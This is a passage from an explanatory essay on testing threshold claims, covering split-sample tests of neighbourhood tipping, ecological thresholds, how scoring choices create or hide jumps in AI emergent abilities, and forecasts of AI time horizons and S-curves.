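A simpler remedy than Hansen's is to estimate θ from some of the data and test it on the rest. The test data played no part in choosing θ, so θ can be treated as fixed and ordinary tests are valid again.

Card and colleagues did this for Thomas Schelling's theory of neighbourhood tipping. In the theory, white residents start to leave once a neighbourhood's minority share passes a certain level, and each departure encourages others, until almost no white residents remain. Card and colleagues used data from 1970 to 2000 on census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people, in more than 100 American metropolitan areas. The driver was a tract's minority share at the start of a decade, and the outcome was the change in its white population over the decade, as a percentage of the tract's initial population. Each city could have its own threshold θ.

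Card and colleagues searched for each city's θ in a random two-thirds of its tracts, then measured the break in the remaining third. The typical tipping point was a minority share of 12% to 14%. In the test tracts, white population growth dropped at θ by 12 percentage points in the 1970s, 14 in the 1980s and 7 in the 1990s, and each drop was several times its standard error. When they used all the tracts for both steps, the breaks were somewhat larger, as expected if searching and measuring in the same data exaggerates the break. The method also produced a candidate θ for Pittsburgh in the 1980s, but a plot of the test tracts there shows a smooth V shape with no break.

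A random split isn't enough to test a forecast, because both parts come from the same decade. A forecast made in 1980 would have to use a θ estimated from the 1970s. Cities' estimated tipping points in the 1970s and 1980s had a correlation of 0.46, so the earlier estimates account for only about a fifth of the variation in the later ones. Noise in the estimates lowers this figure, but a forecaster would have had to use those same noisy estimates.

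A split sample also doesn't show whether the theory's interpretation of the break is correct. Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, repeated the procedure separately for suburbs, for city tracts close to an existing cluster of minority neighbourhoods, and for city tracts farther away. The table gives the break in white population growth at θ, in percentage points.

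| Decade | All tracts | City, near a minority cluster | City, farther away | Suburbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | −12.1 | −6.8 | −1.8 | −13.8 |
| 1980s | −13.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −19.6 |
| 1990s | −7.3 | −5.4 | −3.9 | −3.3 |

In the first two decades, most of the break came from the suburbs, where white residents were moving in, and moving in faster where the minority share was below θ. In the 1970s, the white share of the population fell by 25 points or more in only 4% of suburban tracts, compared with 25% of city tracts near a minority cluster. Davis and colleagues regard the city tracts farther away as the purest test of tipping, because a nearby minority cluster can't affect the result there. The break in those tracts was statistically indistinguishable from zero in the 1970s and 1980s. Near the clusters, white residents did leave as minority residents arrived, but the break averaged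 about 5 points over the three decades.

Davis and colleagues also fitted straight lines close to θ on each side, instead of one smooth curve with a jump, and the break was no longer statistically significant. They don't rely on this result, because Card and colleagues had already said they would count a steep slope around θ as tipping. That definition is reasonable for a study of cities, but anyone writing a kill condition would need to specify how steep the slope must be.

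Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, used the same census data and reached a much more negative conclusion. He fitted a single smooth curve relating a neighbourhood's initial white share to its later change. White residents left mostly white neighbourhoods in greater numbers than mixed ones, whereas Schelling's model implies the opposite. Easterly argues that a break at one point is necessary but not sufficient for tipping, because the model also predicts what happens far from θ.

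The disagreement is partly about what the thesis claims. In the version Easterly tested, neighbourhoods on either side of the tipping point θ drift away from it, towards all white or all minority. Card and his co-authors later argued that tipping is one-sided, so neighbourhoods below θ can stay mixed. If the tipping point is a 13% minority share, a tract just past it is still mostly white, so large losses of white residents from mostly white neighbourhoods may be compatible with their version.

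All three teams used the same census, so the split sample could show only whether chance had produced the break. Forecasters should estimate θ from one body of evidence and test it on another that differs from the first in the same way that the situation being forecast differs from past ones. An engineer who wants to predict jams on a new bridge should estimate θ from some bridges and test it on others, not on randomly chosen mornings from the same bridges.

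### How far past θ the data must reach

Once θ comes from separate evidence, a single observation can be enough for a test. Suppose an advertiser has studied other firms' campaigns and claims that each doubling of a budget adds 1 percentage point to the share of people who recognise the brand until the budget reaches £1 million, and 10 points after that. On the rival view, each doubling adds 4 points throughout. (Both views measure the budget in doublings, a choice that can itself affect whether a kink appears.)

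At £8 million, three doublings past θ, the thesis predicts that recognition will be 30 points higher than at £1 million, and the rival predicts 12. Suppose recognition at £1 million is known exactly, and the survey's random error at £8 million is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. A cut-off of 21 points, halfway between the predictions, is 1.8 standard deviations from each. The error will exceed 1.8 standard deviations in a given direction 3.6% of the time. If the advertiser agrees to give up the thesis when the gain is below 21 points, the rule will therefore reject a true thesis 3.6% of the time and keep a false one equally often.

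| Budget | Gain under the thesis | Gain under the rival | Halfway cut-off | Chance of either error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | 10 | 4 | 7 | 27% |
| £4 million | 20 | 8 | 14 | 12% |
| £8 million | 30 | 12 | 21 | 3.6% |
| £16 million | 40 | 16 | 28 | 0.8% |

When the data extend only one doubling past the threshold, the test is wrong more than a quarter of the time, so the advertiser and a sceptic would do better to agree to wait. They can also get evidence sooner by checking whether growth is slow below £1 million, as the thesis predicts.

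The two sides can move the cut-off from halfway to 18 if the advertiser thinks abandoning a true thesis is worse than keeping a false one for another year. They would then abandon a true thesis 0.8% of the time and keep a false one 12% of the time. They should choose the cut-off before the survey.

A verdict also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Gains of 20 and 10 would both kill the thesis, but a gain of 20 is only about twice as probable under the rival as under the thesis, while a gain of 10 is more than 2,000 times as probable. It makes sense to publish the likelihood ratio alongside the verdict.

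The figure of 3.6% is correct only if the survey at £1 million has no random error. If it has the same random error as the survey at £8 million, the error in the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the chance of a wrong verdict rises to 10%. Averaging four independent surveys at each budget reduces that chance to about 0.5%.

An error in θ matters more. If recognition does start rising faster, but at £2 million instead of £1 million, the gain at £8 million will be 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 points, which is exactly the cut-off. The advertiser would be right about the kink and still lose half the time. That is fair if the claim was about £1 million. If the advertiser thinks θ could be half or double the stated value, the two sides should test at a larger budget, or name a range for θ and calculate the prediction at its upper end.

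### Thresholds that averaging hides

In 2020 the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues published one of the largest searches for thresholds so far. They collected 36 meta-analyses, with 4,601 results, of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and the loss of species. Each result compared a disturbed site or plot with an undisturbed one, for example by plant weight. The pressures ranged from mild to more severe than most of nature has yet experienced, which weakens the objection that thresholds exist but haven't been reached yet.

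Hillebrand and colleagues reasoned that as pressure increases, more systems should pass their thresholds and respond in a new way. The responses should then spread out more, and they might form two clusters. The size of the response changed with pressure in 23 of the 36 meta-analyses. The spread changed significantly in eight, but the pattern fit a new type of response above a threshold in only three of those. None of the 36 showed two clusters. The team concluded that thresholds are rarely detectable in such data and that environmental managers should stop expecting to find them.

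The researchers' own simulations limit what can be concluded from this. The tests generally worked well on artificial data with thresholds and no noise, but their ability to detect thresholds declined quickly when there was moderate noise or when thresholds were at different levels in different places. A test that would miss most thresholds can't provide strong evidence against them, and the researchers said that their analysis did not rule out tipping points. But they argued that thresholds nobody can detect are of little use to a manager.

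Other ecologists replied that pooling had hidden the thresholds. Suppose that ten lakes each turn green abruptly, the first at 10 micrograms of phosphorus per litre, the next at 20, and so on up to 100. The proportion of green lakes then rises by a tenth with every 10 micrograms, so a researcher with one measurement from each of many lakes would see only a gradual trend. To test for the abrupt changes, a researcher would have to follow each lake over time.

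An experiment on zebra mussels shows that a threshold can move when a second stressor is added. In *Tipping point arises earlier under a multiple-stressor scenario*, researchers gave the mussels different amounts of fertiliser for two months and used a test based on Davies's work to look for breaks in mortality. In water of stable salinity, deaths began to climb at 70 grams (p = 0.003). When the researchers also added salt water once a week, they found breaks at 27 and 84 grams, and mortality fell between about 30 and 90 grams before rising again. A manager who applied the 70-gram threshold to an estuary would have been wrong about where mortality changes.

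*Measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets* answers the 2020 analysis with studies of long-term records, including sediments, in which ecosystems reorganised several times in response to outside changes. A reorganisation doesn't prove a threshold, because a sudden change in the driver can cause a sudden response even when the relationship between them is smooth. *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists*, a primer, describes threshold responses as common but difficult to predict.

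In *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy*, Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why the argument had become stuck. The group included Hillebrand and researchers at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, where much of the work on tipping points is done. The causes they named included the dependence of ecosystems on local conditions and a habit of publishing demonstrations of a theory instead of studies that could either support or contradict it.

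Averaging matters most for claims about the whole planet. In 2013 the ecologist Barry Brook and colleagues asked whether life on land has a global tipping point. They accepted that human pressures can push local and regional ecosystems across thresholds. But a threshold would appear in the global total only if ecosystems responded to similar pressure in similar ways at about the same time, or if a change on one continent spread strongly to others. They thought neither was likely and expected relatively smooth change at the global scale, because the many local thresholds would average out, as they do in the ten lakes. Somebody who believes in a global threshold could answer them by identifying and measuring a strong enough link between continents.

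There is only one planet, so nobody can estimate a global threshold θ on one sample of planets and test it on another. The evidence has to come from models, smaller systems or the distant past, and the resulting estimates can be very wide. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* describes a proposal that puts the threshold for global biodiversity somewhere between 30% and 90% of organisms remaining, compared with an undisturbed state. Much of the Earth's land already seems to be below 90%, yet most ecosystems still function, so either the damage is delayed or the upper end of the range is too cautious.

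## Can the choice of measure create or hide a threshold?

Averaging over ten lakes can make ten abrupt changes look like a gradual trend. A measure can also make gradual change look abrupt. Suppose a software robot fills in a customs form in 50 steps, and a mistake in any step makes the form worthless. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p⁵⁰. The table compares this probability with those for shorter and longer forms.

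| Success per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | about 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | about 0% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

If a tester counts only finished forms, a robot filling in 50-step forms looks useless when it gets each step right 90% of the time, but it succeeds more often than not at 99%. The only change is that its steps have become more reliable. In 100 trial forms at 90% per step, there is a 60% chance of no successes at all, and the tester might well conclude that the robot lacks the ability.

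The apparent threshold also depends on the length of the form. The robot completes half its forms at a per-step accuracy of 93.3% if they have 10 steps, 98.6% if they have 50, and 99.7% if they have 200. If the tester counts faulty steps instead of finished forms, the threshold disappears. A 50-step form contains an average of 5 faulty steps at 90% accuracy, 2.5 at 95%, 1 at 98% and 0.5 at 99%.

The formula is only a baseline. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that success at 99% per step falls below one half at 69 steps, but that real systems can do better if they recover from errors, and better or worse if one error makes others more or less likely. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) works out what happens when a checker reviews every step. The checker catches a share c of the errors and repairs a share r of those it catches. It also flags a share f of the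 correct steps by mistake and spoils a share b of those. The success rate per step becomes

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

If p is 95%, and the checker repairs 60% of errors and spoils 1% of correct steps, p′ is about 97%. Success on the 50-step form rises from 8% to about 22%, although the robot itself has not improved.

### What a change of scale can and can't do

A true jump remains a jump under any continuous rescaling of the axes that keeps values in the same order. A kink also remains if the rescaling is smooth and never flat. Steepness can change, because a rescaling such as raising a score between 0 and 1 to the 50th power squeezes most of the scale towards zero and stretches the top end. In practice people have only a handful of data points, and with four points a steep curve looks the same as a jump.

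A pass mark is a more drastic change, because it can create a real jump in the reported results when the underlying quantity has none. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the simplest case, in which a score rises gradually with the size s of an AI system, as z = a log s + b, but the test reports only whether z exceeds a level τ. The reported result then goes from 0 to 1 at a single size. The bridge council could create such a jump by accident. If half the cars stop at every level of traffic, and the council calls a morning "congested" when 30 or more cars stop, its records will show a perfect step at 60 cars a minute.

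The scale of the driver's axis can also make a threshold seem to appear. Suppose an outcome is proportional to computing power. On an axis where each mark is ten times the last, the outcome rises from 0.1% of its final value to 1%, 10% and 100%, so it looks nearly flat and then climbs steeply, whereas on an ordinary axis it is a straight line.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about created thresholds concerns language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text. Their average prediction error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but some skills seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the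 small ones. In the paper's graphs, performance stays close to random guessing up to a critical scale and then rises well above chance. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored almost nothing until they had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they had 68 billion.

Some of the abilities appeared only at very large scale. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of what words mean in context, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later passed the test without the suggested change of architecture. Wei and colleagues concluded that the tasks current models fail are prime candidates for future emergence. That is a reasonable research lead, but as a forecast about any one task it would be a circular threshold, because one could always say that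 a larger model would succeed.

Wei and colleagues also saw that scoring could be part of the explanation. A test that accepts only a perfect answer can make many small improvements look like one large one. They examined six of the emergent tasks and found that the models' error in predicting the correct answer was already falling at sizes where accuracy was flat. But they thought this was not enough of an explanation, partly because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where an answer cannot be partly right.

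In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score had created many of the jumps. Their account is the customs form in another guise. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as digits. Suppose a model with N parameters gets each token right with probability

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

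where c and α are constants and α is negative, so p climbs smoothly towards 1 as N grows. If the scorer accepts only a perfect answer of L tokens, the score is roughly p^L, which looks like a sudden ability when L is large. If the scorer counts wrong tokens, the score is roughly L(1 − p), which changes gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of different sizes with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became steady improvements. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance would. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, where over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One accepts only an exact match, and the other gives full marks if the model assigns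 the highest probability to the correct option and nothing otherwise. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the squared error of its probabilities instead.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose, in networks that compress and reconstruct images. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cut-off they had chosen, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

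Chance can also produce false jumps, for the same reason that a search always finds a threshold. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 measures for each and about 10 families of models, so somebody could notice a jump in any of nearly 90,000 combinations. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, not that such abilities are impossible.

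Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that smooth improvement on some measures for some tasks doesn't show that improvement is smooth on all of them. On a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, even the prediction error, a continuous measure, had a large kink. Performance on several BIG-Bench tasks jumped at the same model size under measures that give partial credit. One of the graphs still showed a visible spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters when replotted on a linear axis instead of a logarithmic one. Wei's most useful point for forecasters was that a smooth measure is valuable if it predicts the abrupt one. At that time he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could make such predictions.

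*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) questions partial credit itself. It points out that anyone can invent a continuous measure for a task, but a measure that ignores the task's structure is unlikely to track progress in learning it. If the right answer is 1,234, then 1,235 and 9,234 get the same partial credit because each has one wrong digit, even though the first is off by 1 and the second by 8,000. A smooth curve for the number of wrong digits could therefore hide an abrupt change in how well a model adds.

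*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance against a model's prediction error in training instead of its size. On two large multiple-choice tests, accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the squared-error score all began to improve once the training error fell below a certain level, so using a continuous score did not remove the turning point.

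Work since 2025 has supported parts of both positions. Smooth measures have done well on Wei's challenge. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that, in a testbed of 25 collections of training text, smooth measures made results on five well-known benchmarks over 80% predictable at 0.01% of the target computing power. On those benchmarks, a forecaster who tracks the right smooth measure can predict results without waiting for the jump.

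But some jumps remain after the change of measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that capabilities appear sharply both during training and across model sizes, even when the score is the probability of the correct token. As causal evidence, it reports that altering a few attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text, brought out a capability earlier than it would have arisen by itself. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous statistics of the text that small models produce as they train.

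A break during the training of one model doesn't establish a threshold across models. The training step at which a capability appears is partly random, according to the 2026 work on attention patterns. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes training runs that fall into two separate groups while the curve for the whole population is gradual. As with the ten lakes, each run may change abruptly, but a forecaster predicting what a given amount of computing power will deliver still has only a probability that rises with computing power.

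*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not others, and that researchers still can't say in general which ones reflect a real change in a model's internal workings. A forecaster who expects a jump therefore can't assume that it is real because one measure changes sharply, or unreal because another changes smoothly.

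### Thresholds stated in hours

The time horizon raises the same problem, because it converts an AI system's results into hours of human work. METR's standard method assumes that tasks get harder for AI by the same amount each time the human working time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in their reanalysis. In the simpler of their two models, the chance p that an AI system succeeds at a task of length t follows

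ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where α is the system's ability, and f is a curve that the data determine, as long as it never falls. With f as a straight line, this is METR's formula, except that all the systems share one slope β. Their second model also lets each task be harder or easier than its length suggests, and lets tasks of the same type resemble one another. It allows for repeated attempts being alike, too. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task would be all successes or all failures, and the real figure is 83%.

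The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes comes from the estimated f. To check that it didn't just fit old data, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both of their models beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

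Suppose that ability rises by 2 units a year, and that each doubling of task length adds 1 unit of difficulty outside the flat region but only 0.1 inside it. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is 3.3 doublings, so it takes 3.3 units of ability, or 20 months. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is also 3.3 doublings, but it takes only 0.33 units, or 2 months. On a chart in minutes, the horizon would seem to speed up sharply at 2 minutes and slow down sharply at 30, even though ability rose at the same pace throughout.

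A forecaster who sets a threshold at so many hours is therefore also making a claim about f. The tasks in the data end at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the curve must stay straight for longer ones. If it has another flat stretch between a day and a month, AI systems will pass a one-month threshold soon after they pass one day, with little extra ability, and the crossing might change very little in practice. If it has a steep stretch there, they will stay below the one-month threshold while still improving.

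This doesn't overturn the exponential trend in time horizons, which Nguyen and Fithian explicitly don't dispute. Their ability estimates, after rescaling, almost exactly match METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match), more closely than their own horizon estimates do. METR's straight line uses results from tasks of every length, so a local flat stretch barely affects it. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart may in effect plot ability, with hours as its labels. If so, a "one-month horizon" on that chart could be a valid level of ability without meaning that the system has a 50% chance of completing a month-long task.

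The curve-fitting method matters for long horizons too. METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the system with the longest horizon, and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the failures on easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve. The altered results would therefore have missed a 10-hour threshold that the original results passed, even though they included more successes. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

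The definition of success can matter even more than the curve. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers rate the answers of 41 language models to more than 12,000 examples of office and other text-based work. Of these answers, 60% were usable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success declined gently with task length at all three standards. At the lowest, a tenfold increase in length reduced success by about 6.6 percentage points.

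When the curve is that flat, a horizon in hours depends almost entirely on the standard. On the fitted curves of Mertens and colleagues, success falls to 50% at roughly 100 hours if the answer only has to be usable, and at about two and a half hours if it has to match an average worker, a difference of about 40 times for the same models and the same answers. Any threshold in hours for this kind of work should specify which standard applies, and hours may be the wrong unit altogether when the curve is this flat.

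### Outcomes that are all or nothing

A measure that changes abruptly is sometimes more appropriate than a smooth one. Wei remarks that somebody who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and unhelpful. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares AI abilities to those of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows smoothly with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Both measures are accurate, but the chance of clearing the hurdle is what matters in a hurdles race. Long chains of reasoning are similar, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it.

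Suppose a robot fills a pharmacy's prescriptions. Having a pharmacist check a prescription costs £1, and an uncaught error costs £1,000 on average. If checking catches every error, it pays to check every prescription when the robot's error rate is above 1 in 1,000 and none when it is below. So even if the error rate falls smoothly from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000, the share of prescriptions worth checking drops from all to none as the rate passes 1 in 1,000.

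A forecaster who tracked only accuracy would see it rise from 99.8% to 99.95% and miss the change in the pharmacist's working day, so here the smooth scale hides the threshold. The forecaster still has to choose the right outcome, though. The pharmacy's cost per prescription stays at £1 until the error rate falls to 1 in 1,000, then starts to fall, reaching 50p at 1 in 2,000. That is a kink, while the number of checks changes in a step. "The robot becomes worthwhile at 1 in 1,000" could mean either, and the two versions need different tests.

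Anyone who claims an all-or-nothing outcome also needs evidence that users behave that way, such as data on when pharmacies stopped checking an earlier machine. The pharmacist might check only the unusual prescriptions, in which case checking would decline gradually. Even if each pharmacy stops abruptly, they might stop at different error rates. A pharmacy where an error costs £10,000 might go on checking until the rate is 1 in 10,000, so the total amount of checking across many pharmacies would still decline gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues said they knew of no study measuring whether people's judgements of AI systems have thresholds of this kind.

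### Naming the scale in advance

Anyone who makes a threshold claim should name the scale before seeing the data and justify it by the outcome that matters. For the pharmacy, the scale might be the share of prescriptions that pharmacists check by hand, because the thesis concerns their jobs. They should also state the pass mark, the method of fitting any curve, and the number of trials. The number of trials matters because, at a success rate of 0.5%, a hundred trials will usually produce no successes, while a thousand will almost always produce at least one.

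The claimant should also state whether the thesis has to hold on a second scale. The pharmacy thesis doesn't have to, since it already includes a smooth fall in the robot's error rate. A claim that the system itself changes at θ does, because a pass mark or a long chain of steps could produce the same graph without any such change. Suppose a researcher predicts that language models will acquire a new way of doing arithmetic at 100 billion parameters, and names two measures, the share of perfect answers and the probability of getting each digit right. If the share of perfect answers rises sharply at 100 billion while the probability of getting each digit right continues along the same smooth curve as before, the thesis has failed.

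## Can a threshold claim be tested before the threshold is reached?

People usually want to know whether a threshold claim is true before the driver reaches θ, but until then the claim and its rival may predict the same data. If they do, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no amount of that data counts for or against the claim.

Growth with a ceiling shows how close two predictions can be. A claim that growth will stall near some level is a threshold claim in reverse, because little changes until the quantity approaches the level, and then growth stops. A quantity that starts at 1, grows exponentially at rate r and levels off at a ceiling K follows a logistic curve, the standard form of S-curve:

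x(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

The table compares pure exponential growth with two such curves at the same moments.

| No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.98 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 19.6 | 16.8 |
| 50 | 47.7 | 33.6 |
| 100 | 91 | 50 |
| 500 | 334 | 83 |

Suppose each measurement has a random error of about 10%. When growth without a ceiling would have reached 5, a reading of 4.8 is only 1.08 times as probable with a ceiling of 100 as with none. When it would have reached 50, a reading of 33.6 is more than 200 times as probable with the ceiling. Growing from 5 to 50 without a ceiling takes 3.3 doublings, or just over a year if the quantity doubles every four months.

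Early readings are even worse for estimating where the ceiling is. If growth without a ceiling would have reached 5, a reading of 4.5 implies a ceiling of 36, 4.8 implies 96, 4.9 implies 196, and 5 implies no ceiling. These figures assume the growth rate is known exactly, but a forecaster has to estimate it from the same data. METR gives this sensitivity as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons, saying that small differences in data from only the left side of the curve can yield "wildly different asymptotes".

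### An S-curve fitted to AI progress

METR's 2025 paper had put the turning point of an S-curve, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve had its turning point on 6 June 2025, about eight months before their preprint appeared in February 2026.

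The S-curve also seemed to fit much better. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so a typical miss was about 5 minutes instead of 18. But this score favoured the S-curve. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where the same percentage error counts equally at 4 minutes and at 4 hours. In raw minutes, a curve that puts GPT-4 at 2 minutes instead of 4 has a squared error of 4, and one that puts GPT-5 at 130 minutes instead of 137 has a squared error of 49. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems. Ge and colleagues had also chosen their S-curve to minimise this score, and it had three adjustable parameters, while the exponential had two.

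The curve's ceiling can't have been much above 5 hours. METR put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve's average squared error over 15 systems was 27, so it can't have missed any one of them by more than about 20 minutes. It was therefore at about 2 hours 37 minutes or less when GPT-5 came out. By then it had passed its turning point, where a logistic curve is at half its ceiling.

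METR had already published a result close to that limit. It added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page on 19 December 2025 at nearly 5 hours, but the preprint's data stop one system earlier. Then OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the preprint came out, according to *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the think tank FAI. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had been released only two months earlier.

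The 12-hour figure is rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* attributes that width to a shortage of very long tasks and a test that the best systems had nearly saturated. METR also reports that changing its set of tasks in late January raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%. If the new tasks also inflated the Opus 4.6 figure by 55%, the equivalent on the old ones would be nearly 8 hours, still well above the five-hour ceiling, although the bottom of the interval would be about 3.4 hours. This result is strong evidence against the ceiling but doesn't settle the matter alone. Later results pointed the same way. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

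In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks the forecast by Ge and colleagues first in a mock hall of fame for S-curves called too early. Second are forecasters who predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, while it continued at the same rate. Third are United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to flatten. Alexander accepts that all exponential growth ends, but not that it tends to end just when somebody analyses it.

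FAI went further and said the new models were "effectively debunking the paper in real time". That is fair for the single S-curve, but Ge and colleagues had a second model, which they used for their long-term forecast. It treats a system's horizon as a product:

horizon = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is the release date, b is the ability of the underlying language model, r is the contribution of training it to reason step by step before answering, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves, with estimated turning points of 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r. This model's projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so no language model released in February could have refuted it.

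Ge and colleagues also proved that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows roughly exponentially, though at a declining rate, until the last curve flattens. The past exponential trend could therefore have come from a series of separate breakthroughs, so it can't settle whether another will arrive. Ge and colleagues say that progress will plateau unless a significant breakthrough happens, which is circular if the only sign of a breakthrough is that progress continues. To avoid this, they could have defined a breakthrough by something other than the horizon, such as a new training method that several laboratories adopt, and published the highest horizon their model allowed for December 2026.

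They presented the work as an attempt to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not as a forecast to bet on, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They acknowledged that they had measured every error on the data used for fitting, that the comparison with METR's curve was unfair, and that nobody had validated the assumption that the two abilities multiply. They also asked researchers to check which model had forecast better as new data came in. They were right on the narrower point that a good fit to past data doesn't settle what will happen next.

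For trends that nobody understands, Alexander suggests defaulting to Lindy's law, under which a trend is expected to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, the chance that it ends within the next s years is s/(7 + s), which is 22% for two years and 50% for seven. The result depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. The faster growth in time horizons since 2024 is only about two years old, so it has a 50% chance of ending within two years. The rule gives a starting probability, but it includes no mechanism that an observation could contradict.

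### Deriving the threshold from separate evidence

A claimant can avoid this problem by calculating θ from something measurable today. The bridge engineer's figure of 60, for example, could come from the gaps drivers leave between cars. At 15 metres a second, a five-metre car takes a third of a second to pass a given point. If drivers leave a gap of one and two-thirds seconds, one car passes every 2 seconds, so a lane carries at most 30 cars a minute and two lanes into town carry 60. The council can check the gaps with a stopwatch years before traffic reaches 60. If drivers on this bridge leave only one second, the calculation gives 90, and the claim about 2030 has already failed.

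The council can also test the theory on a smaller scale. The calculated threshold for a single lane is 30 cars a minute, so the council could close one lane for a week when traffic is 40 cars a minute. If the cars keep flowing, drivers must need less room than the engineer assumed, and the figures of 30 and 60 are both wrong. A jam would be weaker evidence for the engineer's theory, because merging into one lane also causes hold-ups.

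For epidemics, such a calculation works well enough to be useful. If each infected person infects R others when nobody is immune, the outbreak starts to shrink once a share 1 − 1/R of the population is immune. Epidemiologists can estimate R from early cases, long before immunity nears that level. The threshold is 50% with R = 2 and 67% with R = 3, so even a sizeable error in R moves it only moderately. The formula assumes that people mix evenly and don't change their behaviour, and epidemiologists can check both assumptions early too.

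Alexander gives aircraft speed records as another example. Each type of engine improved until it reached its limit, and a good engineer could have calculated that ramjets would reach theirs at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. AI forecasters are in a worse position. They can estimate how many data centres companies will build, but, as Alexander points out, nobody knows why larger models keep getting better or whether that will stop.

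Ecologists have deliberately pushed a whole lake over its threshold. Quanta Magazine's *The Math of Catastrophe* describes the experiment at Peter Lake in Michigan, which had two stable states. In the murky state, there were few largemouth bass, so minnows flourished and ate the water fleas that would otherwise have eaten the algae. In the clear state, bass kept the minnows down. The researchers began adding bass in 2008. The lake stayed murky for a while and then turned clear, as a model with only bass, minnows, fleas and algae had predicted. Because the researchers controlled the driver, the experiment is much better evidence for a threshold than a record of a lake that changed by itself. However, it doesn't establish the threshold level for a different lake, and researchers can't run a similar experiment on the Atlantic.

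### Warning signs before the crossing

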